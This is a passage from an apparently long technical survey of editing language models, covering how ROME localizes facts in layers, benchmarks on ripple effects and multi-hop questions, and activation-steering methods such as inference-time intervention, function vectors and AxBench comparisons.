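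One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should end in "German". They first found that layer 9 was the earliest layer after which Merkel's name needed no further processing. To see which earlier layers were necessary, they ran the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English", and used Gates's states in the layers they wanted to bypass. When they sent the initial vectors for Merkel's name directly to layer 5, the model answered "English", so they had skipped too much. Sending the vectors to layer 4 produced "German". From there, the longest jump that preserved the answer was to layer 8.

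On average, this processing finished at about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Nearly all facts needed several layers, and those layers were not all consecutive for 33.1% of facts in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen.

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring it to end at such an early layer. They found an alternative set of layers for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternatives were longer and ended much deeper in the network, at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, they could combine the start of one set with the end of the other and still get the right answer.

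These experiments show what the layers can do under intervention. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use the deeper layers this way in normal runs, or whether the alternatives are just remnants of training. The depth at which the alternatives ended also depended on the procedure. When they bypassed layers without inserting Gates's states, the alternatives in LLaMA ended at about layer 18 on average, instead of 14. Their search tried only a small share of the possible combinations, so there may be many more alternatives.

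Even for a single fact, the layer that tracing identifies can change with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced three prompts about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL, all with the answer "Paris". The strongest effect was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 when the prompt described the tower as the most iconic structure in the city. Two wordings of a fact about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples from a demonstration of their tool. The layers all fall in roughly the same region, so the examples support using tracing to find a region but not a single layer.

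Redundancy would help explain why ROME succeeds in so many places. Hase and colleagues suggested in 2023 that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but they saw a problem with that conjecture. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters. They cited Sumu Zhao's work on BERT as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, although Meng and colleagues had used the same work to support the conjecture.

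To get around this difficulty, Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing the subject's state at a stage the computation has to pass through, wherever the original information came from. The conjecture would then be roughly right about inserting facts but wrong about how a model stores the facts it already has. For example, editing one layer could make the model give "Paris" as the Space Needle's location, even if it had needed several layers to arrive at "Seattle".

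## Which consequences follow from an edited fact, 2023 to 2026

An edited model can arrive at a new answer by a different route from the one it used for the old answer, so nothing guarantees that related answers will change as well. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Several other answers ought to change with it:

- **The reverse statement:** a list of famous towers in Rome should include the Eiffel Tower, and a list for Paris should not.
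- **Related facts:** the tower is now in Italy.
- **Questions with two steps:** the river that runs through the tower's city is the Tiber, not the Seine.
- **Other names:** "La tour Eiffel" is in Rome too.

The tower's height, on the other hand, should stay the same.

### What the edited key reaches

ROME stores the new location under a key that it takes from the last token of the subject's name. The update formula also shows how much of the change any other key *k* receives:

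*W*₁*k* − *W*₀*k* = (*v*∗ − *W*₀*k*∗) × (*d*ᵀ*k* ÷ *d*ᵀ*k*∗)

The last bracket is 1 if a prompt produces the same key as the edit, so the layer's output changes by the full amount, and 0 if *k* is at right angles to *d*, so the output stays the same. Paraphrases usually contain the subject's name, so they get most of the change. But the prompt "The famous tower in Rome is called the" does not contain the name "Eiffel Tower", so nothing in it produces the edit's key.

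In 2022, an early critique of ROME on an online forum gave examples of such cases. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model completed that sentence with "Colosseum". When the prompt was about the famous tower in Paris, the model wrote "Eiffel Tower" and only then said it was in Rome. After an edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model gave French when the prompt used his name but Spanish when it referred to "the founder of Amazon". An edit about where cheese comes from affected some kinds of cheese but not the word "fromage". These are only a few examples, but they are consistent with Meng and colleagues' earlier acknowledgement that ROME needs a second edit to change the reverse statement.

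Even when the name appears, its key depends partly on the words around it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the keys that GPT-J produced for 500 subjects in two differently worded prompts. The average cosine similarity between a subject's two keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. When ROME made its edits at later layers, its success on reworded questions fell in much the same way.

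### The reverse statement

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a test of whether a model can recall an edited fact in the reverse direction. In one example, the edit makes Paris the capital of England instead of France, and the test question is "What is the capital of England?" They used such questions only for relations where the reverse has a single answer. The reverse of "Who wrote *The Trial*?", for instance, is "What did Kafka write?", which has many answers.

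With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.45% of the original prompts and 0.88% of the reverse questions. ROME's figures were 98.69% and 0.24%. Most editors did not make the right reverse answer more likely than before. The exception was IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact into the prompt with worked examples. With IKE, the model answered 51.78% of the reverse questions correctly, and most of its errors were the original answers. Adding examples to the prompt also helped models edited with ROME or MEMIT, but these models still did worse than the unedited model with IKE. Xu and colleagues suspect that the weight edits had damaged the models' ability to use what was in the prompt.

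Editing methods are only partly responsible for this failure. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that language models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions about B, and they called this the reversal curse. Some training methods reduce it by having the model predict missing words from the text on both sides. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that these methods work only if training makes the model predict the first entity as well as the second. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Consistent with this, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that even in models that read text in both directions, an edit under one key can fail to change the answer to the reverse question. It proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement.

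A model can nevertheless learn to connect the two directions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small transformers on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out every statement about who was whose mother or father. All the models memorized the training data, but only some of those trained with strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small, could work out the missing parents.

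In the successful models, a "bilinear" formula could tell true facts from false ones:

score = *s*ᵀ*M*ᵣ*o*

Here *s* and *o* are the model's internal vectors for two people, and *M*ᵣ is a matrix for the relation *r*, such as "husband". Because *s*ᵀ*M*ᵣ*o* equals *o*ᵀ*M*ᵣᵀ*s*, the transposed matrix describes the reverse relation, "wife". Multiplying the matrices for two relations gives a matrix for a two-step relation, such as the husband of someone's mother.

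Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one layer to change who a woman's husband was. Nearly every model learned the new fact, but only those with the bilinear structure also changed who the husband's wife and the children's father were. Across models, the accuracy of the formula explained 94% of the variance in how well edits spread. The best layers to edit were 1 to 4, although the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. This is further evidence that the place where researchers can read information is not always the best place to change it. Kim and colleagues do not know whether large language models, trained on ordinary text, have this structure.

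### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for all the changes that ought to follow from an edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, uses six criteria to test facts within two steps of the edited one. The examples in the table are for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

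| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | Carminowe's profession is now a profession of one of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
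| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The edits include 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and test questions that the model could answer before the edit. A low score therefore means that the edit failed to spread or did damage, rather than just that the model lacked the relevant facts.

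Average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and MEND was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. When the subject was referred to by another name, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. The example of Amazon's founder differs because it uses a description rather than a name. A model has to identify whom a description refers to, and it may do so only after the edited layer.

On GPT-2 XL, the averages for the harder criteria were as follows:

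| | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

ROME's low score for relation specificity makes sense because its key leaves out the relation, so an edit about Prince's siblings can also change the answer about his mother. But the key can't fully explain the two compositionality scores. The subject's name appears in the questions for the first but not the second, so ROME should do much better on the first, yet it scored almost the same on both.

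Popular subjects were harder on one measure, logical generalization. ROME's accuracy on GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

A simple baseline left the weights unchanged and put the new fact at the start of the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. With the fact in the prompt, LLaMA did about as well as the far larger GPT-3 on two of the three sets of edits.

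The comparison favours prompting in one way, since each test prompt contained exactly the fact the question depended on. A deployed system with thousands of corrections would have to find the right one first. Still, the result shows that these models could often work out the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt, and less often when it had been edited into their weights.

The two approaches also produced different kinds of errors. LLaMA declined to answer in 71% of its errors when the fact was in the prompt, compared with 45% after a ROME edit. More of the errors after ROME edits were wrong names or unrelated text.

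### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that combine two to four facts. One example is "In which city is the employer of WALL-E's creator headquartered?" The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

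The chains use only facts that GPT-J could recall individually. Each question comes in three wordings, and Zhong and colleagues counted it as correct if the model answered any of them correctly. The table shows GPT-J's results in percent when they made the edits for one question at a time. For the last column, they prompted the model to write out the intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting).

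| | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Whole question | Whole question, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning with Zhu's constraint | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J answered fewer than half of these questions before any edits, so it already had difficulty combining facts. But that does not explain the drop from 40.5% to 7.0% with MEMIT, when the edited model could still recall every fact in 91.3% of the chains. Writing out the steps helped ROME most, probably because the text then includes the edited subject's name, which can produce the right key.

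The drop was even larger for real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming the British prime minister. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled all the new facts but answered only 0.3% of the longer questions, or 11.3% when it reasoned step by step. After MEND edits, it answered 38.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and Zhong and colleagues could only guess why.

The paper's alternative, MeLLo, stores the edits as sentences outside the model, much as SERAC does, but without training extra networks. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and gives a tentative answer to each. A search program then finds the stored edit closest to the smaller question, and the model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer. If the model has answered "Boris Johnson" and the stored edit names Sunak, it switches to Sunak and moves on to the next question, whom Sunak married.

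Using MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the questions about false facts when the memory held the edits for one question, and 14.2% when it held the edits for all 3,000. MEMIT's accuracy fell to 5.4% with all the edits. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, fell from 52.1% to 30.9% with MeLLo. MeLLo avoids damaging the model, but it has to retrieve every relevant edit, which becomes harder as the number of edits grows. A model can also reach the right final answer despite a mistake in an earlier step, so *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to be right.

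### Editing more layers

One explanation for these failures is that a single layer cannot handle both steps of a two-step question. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", a model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall its country. Suppose an edit in layer 5 changes the Burj Khalifa's country to Spain. If the model identifies the building only at layer 10, its computation has passed the edited layer, and it may still answer with the old country. Researchers call this problem "hopping too late".

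He and colleagues tested the idea by making ROME edits at different layers of GPT-J. When the edited fact came first in the chain, accuracy on two-step questions fell from 28.3% for edits at layer 5 to 3.3% for edits at layer 20. When it came second, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.0%. These results fit the design of IFMET, an earlier method that edits both shallow and deep layers. He and colleagues inserted copies of the same fact into as many as six layers, which raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%.

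With six copies, the CounterFact score for neighbouring facts fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the edited model's text became far more repetitive. The gain in accuracy is less convincing because it came entirely from questions where the edited fact was the second step. The new object is the final answer to those questions, so a model that names Spain too readily would do well on them. When the edited fact came first, accuracy fell slightly, to 23.3%, and the model often stopped at the intermediate answer.

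### Adding implied facts, or training on them

Another approach is to work out the consequences and edit them too. ChainEdit, cited in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), uses logical rules to extend an edit along a chain of implied facts. Such rules can cover the other spouse's side of a marriage or the country a city belongs to, but someone has to supply them, and they do not cover consequences that are merely likely. Each added fact is also another edit, which adds to the risk of cumulative damage.

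Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, instead trained models to use the new fact. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A language model writes a short background story about the change, for example one in which Robert Sterling becomes the head of McDonald's.
2. The model that is to learn the fact writes questions that need it as an intermediate step, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
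3. One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt. A second copy, which usually doesn't see the story, learns to match the first copy's probabilities.

The training fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of calculating an edit directly. The goal is to make permanent what the model can do when the fact is in its prompt.

The table shows the percentage of multi-step questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly without writing out its reasoning. The realistic updates concern people such as company heads and officials, and the newcomers have invented names. The false facts come from a version of MQuAKE from which Gao and colleagues had removed illogical edits and questions the original model could not answer.

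| | Realistic updates | False facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| MEMIT | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 | 17.6 |
| Same training, single-step questions | 88.7 | 36.0 |
| Full method | 93.8 | 89.0 |

For realistic updates, training without multi-step questions still produced most of the improvement. The questions made a large difference only for false facts. Replacing the stories with bare statements lowered the scores substantially. When its prompt contained a bare statement, the model sometimes wrote that the fact conflicted with the real world and that it was only going along with the user.

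Written-out reasoning caused a similar problem. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on final answers, its accuracy on false facts fell from 89.0% to 43.6% once it had to write out its reasoning. In one case it recalled the new fact, that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, but then called it fictional and reverted to what it had learned before the edit. Training on written-out reasoning raised accuracy to 83.0%. Gao and colleagues also saw models apply new facts where they did not belong, and left open the problem of updates that conflict over time.

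### What an edit leaves open

All these tests depend on knowing what should follow from an edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) question whether anyone knows this. Philosophers have long studied how a rational person should revise beliefs after learning something that contradicts them, and they have not agreed on a general answer. Model editing has the same problem, because an edit request specifies one new answer and leaves everything else open.

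An edit can leave its consequences ambiguous. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau become compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from some third country, and the edit provides no basis for choosing. More extreme edits are harder still. If the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and whether NASA lied about it. Even moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome is ambiguous. If workers moved it last year, it still stood in Paris for the 1889 World's Fair, but if Eiffel built it in Rome, it did not.

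Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with model editing. Some concern missing context, such as who is supplying the new fact and how far to trust them. Others concern consequences that are only probable. For example, learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

To get a definite standard, they built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right probabilities. Its 204 million tokens of text describe people and places from the database Wikidata, with links between certain facts, so that a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on this text and compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which calculates probabilities from the same text and updates them by the rules of probability.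 For occupations, the reasoner uses

*P*(job) = Σ *P*(job | school) × *P*(school)

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose 80% of a law school's graduates and 10% of an art school's become lawyers. If new evidence raises the probability that someone attended the law school from 5% to 95%, and the art school is the only alternative, the probability that this person is a lawyer should rise from 13.5% to 76.5%.

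Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with a rank-one change to its MLP matrices, a method that earlier work had found competitive with ROME. The edited model gave the new answer to the original prompt every time. But when the edit also changed the ideal reasoner's answer to a linked question, the model answered that question correctly only 1% of the time. For example, changing one woman's university should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change.

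This standard is exact only because the artificial world is so simple. There, a person's occupation is drawn at random from the jobs common among graduates of the same school, so it depends only on the school. In real life, correcting the university in a film producer's biography is no reason to conclude that the person is a politician instead. The experiment shows that the edited model failed to follow the rules of the artificial world, but in a model of the real world, the occupation should often stay the same after such an edit. Hase and colleagues also note that other Bayesian models are possible and that a larger transformer might do better.

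Other tests contain similar choices. Cohen and colleagues counted it as an error if Prince's mother changed when he gained a sibling, although siblings usually share a mother. Kim and colleagues required a woman's new husband to become the father of her children, which follows in their invented families but not when a real woman remarries. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of their questions and found them all sound, but they were checking that the subject and object were of suitable types, not that the expected consequence had to follow. In some of these cases, declining to answer may be the most sensible response, yet the benchmark counts it as a failure.

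The objection is a good reason to distrust small differences between scores, but it does not account for the largest failures, because some consequences of an edit are clear. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy, however it got there. If a country has a new prime minister, who that person is married to is a matter of record. On questions of that kind in MQuAKE, GPT-J, writing out its steps, was right 11.3% of the time after ROME edits and 85.9% of the time with MeLLo, which left the model's weights unchanged and gave it the new fact to read.

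## Editing activations instead of weights, 2022 to 2026

Bau and colleagues removed trees from generated images of churches by forcing a few units to zero. This didn't change the generator's weights, so they could get the original generator back by no longer intervening. Activation edits to language models can be undone in the same way. They take little compute, no damage builds up in the weights, and users can change an edit's strength, or drop it, from one run to the next. But a program has to apply the edit on every run, and it needs access to the model's internal states. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues point out in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) that companies generally don't give that access when they offer a model only through an online interface.

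### Writing an attribute into a name

The closest counterpart to ROME is REMEDI, which Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) introduced in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*. It changes what a model takes to be true of a subject by changing the state at the last token of the subject's name:

1. The model reads a text that gives the new attribute, such as "plays the oboe". The program averages the states at those tokens to get a vector *h*ₐₜₜᵣ.
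2. A matrix *W* and a vector *b* convert this average into a change, which the program adds to the state at the name:

*z* = *h*ₑₙₜᵢₜᵧ + *Wh*ₐₜₜᵣ + *b*

3. The model continues its run with *z* in place of the old state, at one token and one layer.

*W* and *b* are the same for every fact, and they are trained while the language model's own weights stay fixed. If John plays the oboe, for example, the edited model should complete "John went to work at" with "the concert hall". The training rewards such completions, penalizes the old answer, and penalizes changes to the predictions between the name and the answer. Training took 5,000 examples. ROME needs no training examples, but it has to search for a new value vector for each fact, while a trained REMEDI produces each edit directly.

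Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J on 5,000 other facts from CounterFact. In the table, "essence" measures how closely the model's descriptions of the subject before and after the edit resemble each other. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | New fact preferred | Neighbouring facts | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |
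| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 28.6 |

REMEDI gets a perfect score for neighbouring facts because it applies the edit only to the chosen subject. A deployed system would first have to select the edits relevant to a prompt, which was also the hard part of SERAC. The low essence score shows that the edits often changed more about the subject than the one fact. After an edit moved Wiener schnitzel to Japan, for example, GPT-J described it as an anime series.

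REMEDI was also tested on the consequences of an edit. When it gave everyday objects a new property, such as an olive being made of metal, the probability of related properties, such as being shiny, rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Stating the new property in the prompt raised it by only 0.4 points. However, the training examples for this test were pairs of related properties, so REMEDI had been trained on the same kind of inference, and the result may not show that it succeeds where weight edits usually fail.

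REMEDI can also reinforce information that a model ignores in its prompt. GPT-J chose the right occupation for 55% of people when given a sentence from each person's biography, and for 71% when REMEDI also added that sentence's information to the model's representation of the person's name. Llama 2 13B improved only from 71% to 72%. Hernandez and colleagues note that most of their example prompts already worked in GPT-4 without editing.

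*SAKE* (2025) collects a model's states for many wordings of a fact, with and without a context that leads to the new answer, and fits a map from the states without the context to those with it. It applies the map only to inputs that a detector identifies as relevant to the edit. The original version works at the last layer, but *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reports more consistent results from steering several middle and late layers.

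### Steering with a difference of means

Most activation edits aim at a general tendency and not a fact. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find steering vectors that made a model produce particular sentences. A year later, several groups found that they could calculate useful vectors by subtraction:

*v* = mean state for positive examples − mean state for negative examples

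The edit adds α*v* to a state, where α is the strength.

Suppose a state has two numbers. Two friendly texts give the states (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two hostile texts on the same subjects give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so *v* is (2, 0). The second number depends only on the subject, so it cancels out. With α = 1.5, a new state of (1, 5) becomes (4, 5).

Like a steering vector, ROME's update adds a fixed vector to a layer's output, but at a strength that depends on the input's key. A steering vector has no key, so its strength is the same for every input.

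Turner and colleagues showed that one pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. They subtracted GPT-2 XL's states for a blank space from its states for "weddings" and added the difference near the start of a new prompt. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% before. The vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings by 12.5% and hardly changed it on other sentences, whereas putting the word "weddings" in the prompt raised perplexity on the other sentences by 13.2%. Changing a text's tone had larger side effects. A vector for love minus hate raised the share of negative film reviews that Llama 3 continued positively from 41.7% to 66.9%, but it also more than doubled a measure of how unnatural the text was.

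They also tried to relocate the Eiffel Tower, using a vector equal to the difference between the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". GPT-2 XL then wrote that people who want to see the tower flock to the Vatican, and praised the dome of St Peter's. This was the best of three completions, and the vector seems to have made the model write about Rome in general instead of changing the tower's location.

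### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used differences of means to make models more truthful. Wang and Veitch later tested this method with random heads. (An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each contribute to the running state.) Both groups used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

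Of the linear classifiers that they trained on single heads in LLaMA-7B, the best told true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time, although the model itself gave true answers to only about 32% of the questions. The information was evidently present in the model but often failed to affect what it wrote. They chose the 48 heads with the best classifiers and shifted the output of each one:

new output = old output + ασθ

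where θ is the direction from the mean for false answers to the mean for true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activity along that direction.

Their main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative. The shift raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. When they made the shift too strong, the model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which is true but uninformative. The same directions also improved results on three other question sets, including MMLU, where accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, so the effect was not limited to common misconceptions.

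Putting examples in the prompt still worked better than the intervention. When each method could use 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 43.5% with the intervention, 36.1% with fine-tuning and 49.5% with examples in the prompt. Combining the examples with the intervention raised the score to 51.4%.

The shift is the same for every input, so developers can make it permanent by adding it to the layer's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Li and colleagues released a version of Llama 2 edited this way. The model no longer needs a program to intervene on each run, but the shift is now a weight edit that users can no longer switch off.

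### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors that carry a task. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After a few pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", for instance, a model will complete "fast:" with "slow". The group, which included Bau, looked for the states that hold the task itself, using a method similar to causal tracing:

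1. They ran GPT-J on many prompts with ten examples of the same task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They repeated this for every head over many tasks and kept the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest average effects. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector.
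4. They added the vector to the state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. The new prompts contained no examples, and Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

| | Without the vector | With the vector |
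|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

GPT-J scored only 9.5% when the average of the whole state was added instead of the sum from the ten heads, so choosing the heads by their effects was important.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, well beyond the format they came from, and could override the prompt. GPT-J normally completes "The word *x* can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 2.4% of the time, but the antonym vector raised this to 52.7%. The French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after it had translated the requested word.

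Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for repeating the last item, and subtracted the one for repeating the first. With the combined vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% when it had examples.

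### Inputs that go the wrong way

These experiments mostly report averages, which can hide failures on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used 40 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, and calculated a difference-of-means vector for each set. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how far the model's preference moved towards the answer that showed the trait. The slope of preference against strength is positive if steering works on that question and negative if it has the opposite effect.

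In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the examples. A vector that seems to represent a trait may therefore partly represent the question's format.

They also tested generalization by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average. The correlation between the two results was 0.89 in Llama 2 and 0.69 in a Qwen model. Vectors also tended to transfer less well between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently. This trend is weak, but it is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

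*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences within each pair of examples point in similar directions. In the example with friendly and hostile texts, the two differences were (3, 0) and (1, 0), which point in the same direction. If the friendly texts had given (4, 5) and (2, −1), the differences would have been (3, 4) and (1, −4). Their mean would still be (2, 0), although neither difference points in that direction.

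Newer methods try to adapt to each input. *IDEEA* (2026) treats using one vector for every input as the main limitation of earlier methods, and instead chooses a direction based on the input. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) keeps the vector but tries to predict from the model's internal states whether steering will succeed, before the model finishes its answer.

### Against prompting and fine-tuning

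*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison with simpler methods, tests how well each method makes two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, bring 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2, separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero.

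They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. For detection, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

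LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

Prompting ranked first, and its lead over the difference of means was large even though Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. LoReFT, which also edits activations, beat LoRA, so the results do not show that activation edits are weak in general. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it learns a change to the states and leaves the original weights alone. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the change depends on the state being edited.

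The ranking of sparse autoencoders is less certain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated descriptions of the learned directions may have hurt the autoencoders' performance, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. AxBench also measures specificity only in part. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following, so a vector could damage the model's arithmetic without scoring lower.

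### A direction instead of a place

Steering is based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, whereas ROME is based on the assumption that a fact is stored in a specific place in the weights. Turner and colleagues explicitly hypothesized that the direction for a feature such as love versus hate stays about the same across a broad range of inputs.

There is good evidence that the direction of the shift matters. When Li and colleagues shifted the chosen heads in LLaMA-7B along random directions, the model scored 31.2% for true and informative answers, almost the same as the 30.5% it scored without any shift. Shifting along the difference of means raised the score to 42.3%, but the direction their classifiers used to recognize true answers raised it to only 34.8%. The gap was clearer in AxBench, where a linear classifier detected concepts about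 as well as the difference of means but was much worse at steering. A direction that works for detecting a concept is not necessarily good for changing it, and the same is true of layers in weight editing.

The evidence is weaker for the idea that each concept has one direction of its own. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors pointing in clearly different directions could have effects on behaviour that were indistinguishable in its tests. Those experiments covered only five traits in two models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites an earlier, more extreme case in which more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors all produced the same behaviour.

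Two very different vectors can have the same effect if much of what they add does not affect later layers. For example, if only the first of three numbers affects those layers, the vectors (2, 20, 0) and (2, 0, 20) have exactly the same effect, although they are almost at right angles. Success with either vector would therefore not show that the model represents the concept along that direction.

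Success on similar inputs also doesn't show that a direction works everywhere. Tan and colleagues point out that a smooth function is nearly a straight line over a small enough range, so a vector can work near the examples it came from even if the concept has no constant direction. The reversed effects they found are hard to reconcile with a direction that means the same thing for every input, although poorly chosen examples could also have caused them.

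A steered model can also reach its answer differently from a prompted one. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared how an instruction and a steering vector change a model's states. At the layer where single-layer methods add their vector, steering moved the model's state further from the prompted state, though the steered state came closer to it in later layers.

The evidence therefore favours a more modest assumption: many directions can influence a behaviour, some much better than others, but none has to be where the model stores the concept. The same doubt applies to facts. Makelov and colleagues found a link between interventions that work through dormant pathways and rank-one fact edits, which they offered to explain why an edit's success reveals so little about where the model had stored the fact.

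## Editing text-to-image models, 2023 to 2026

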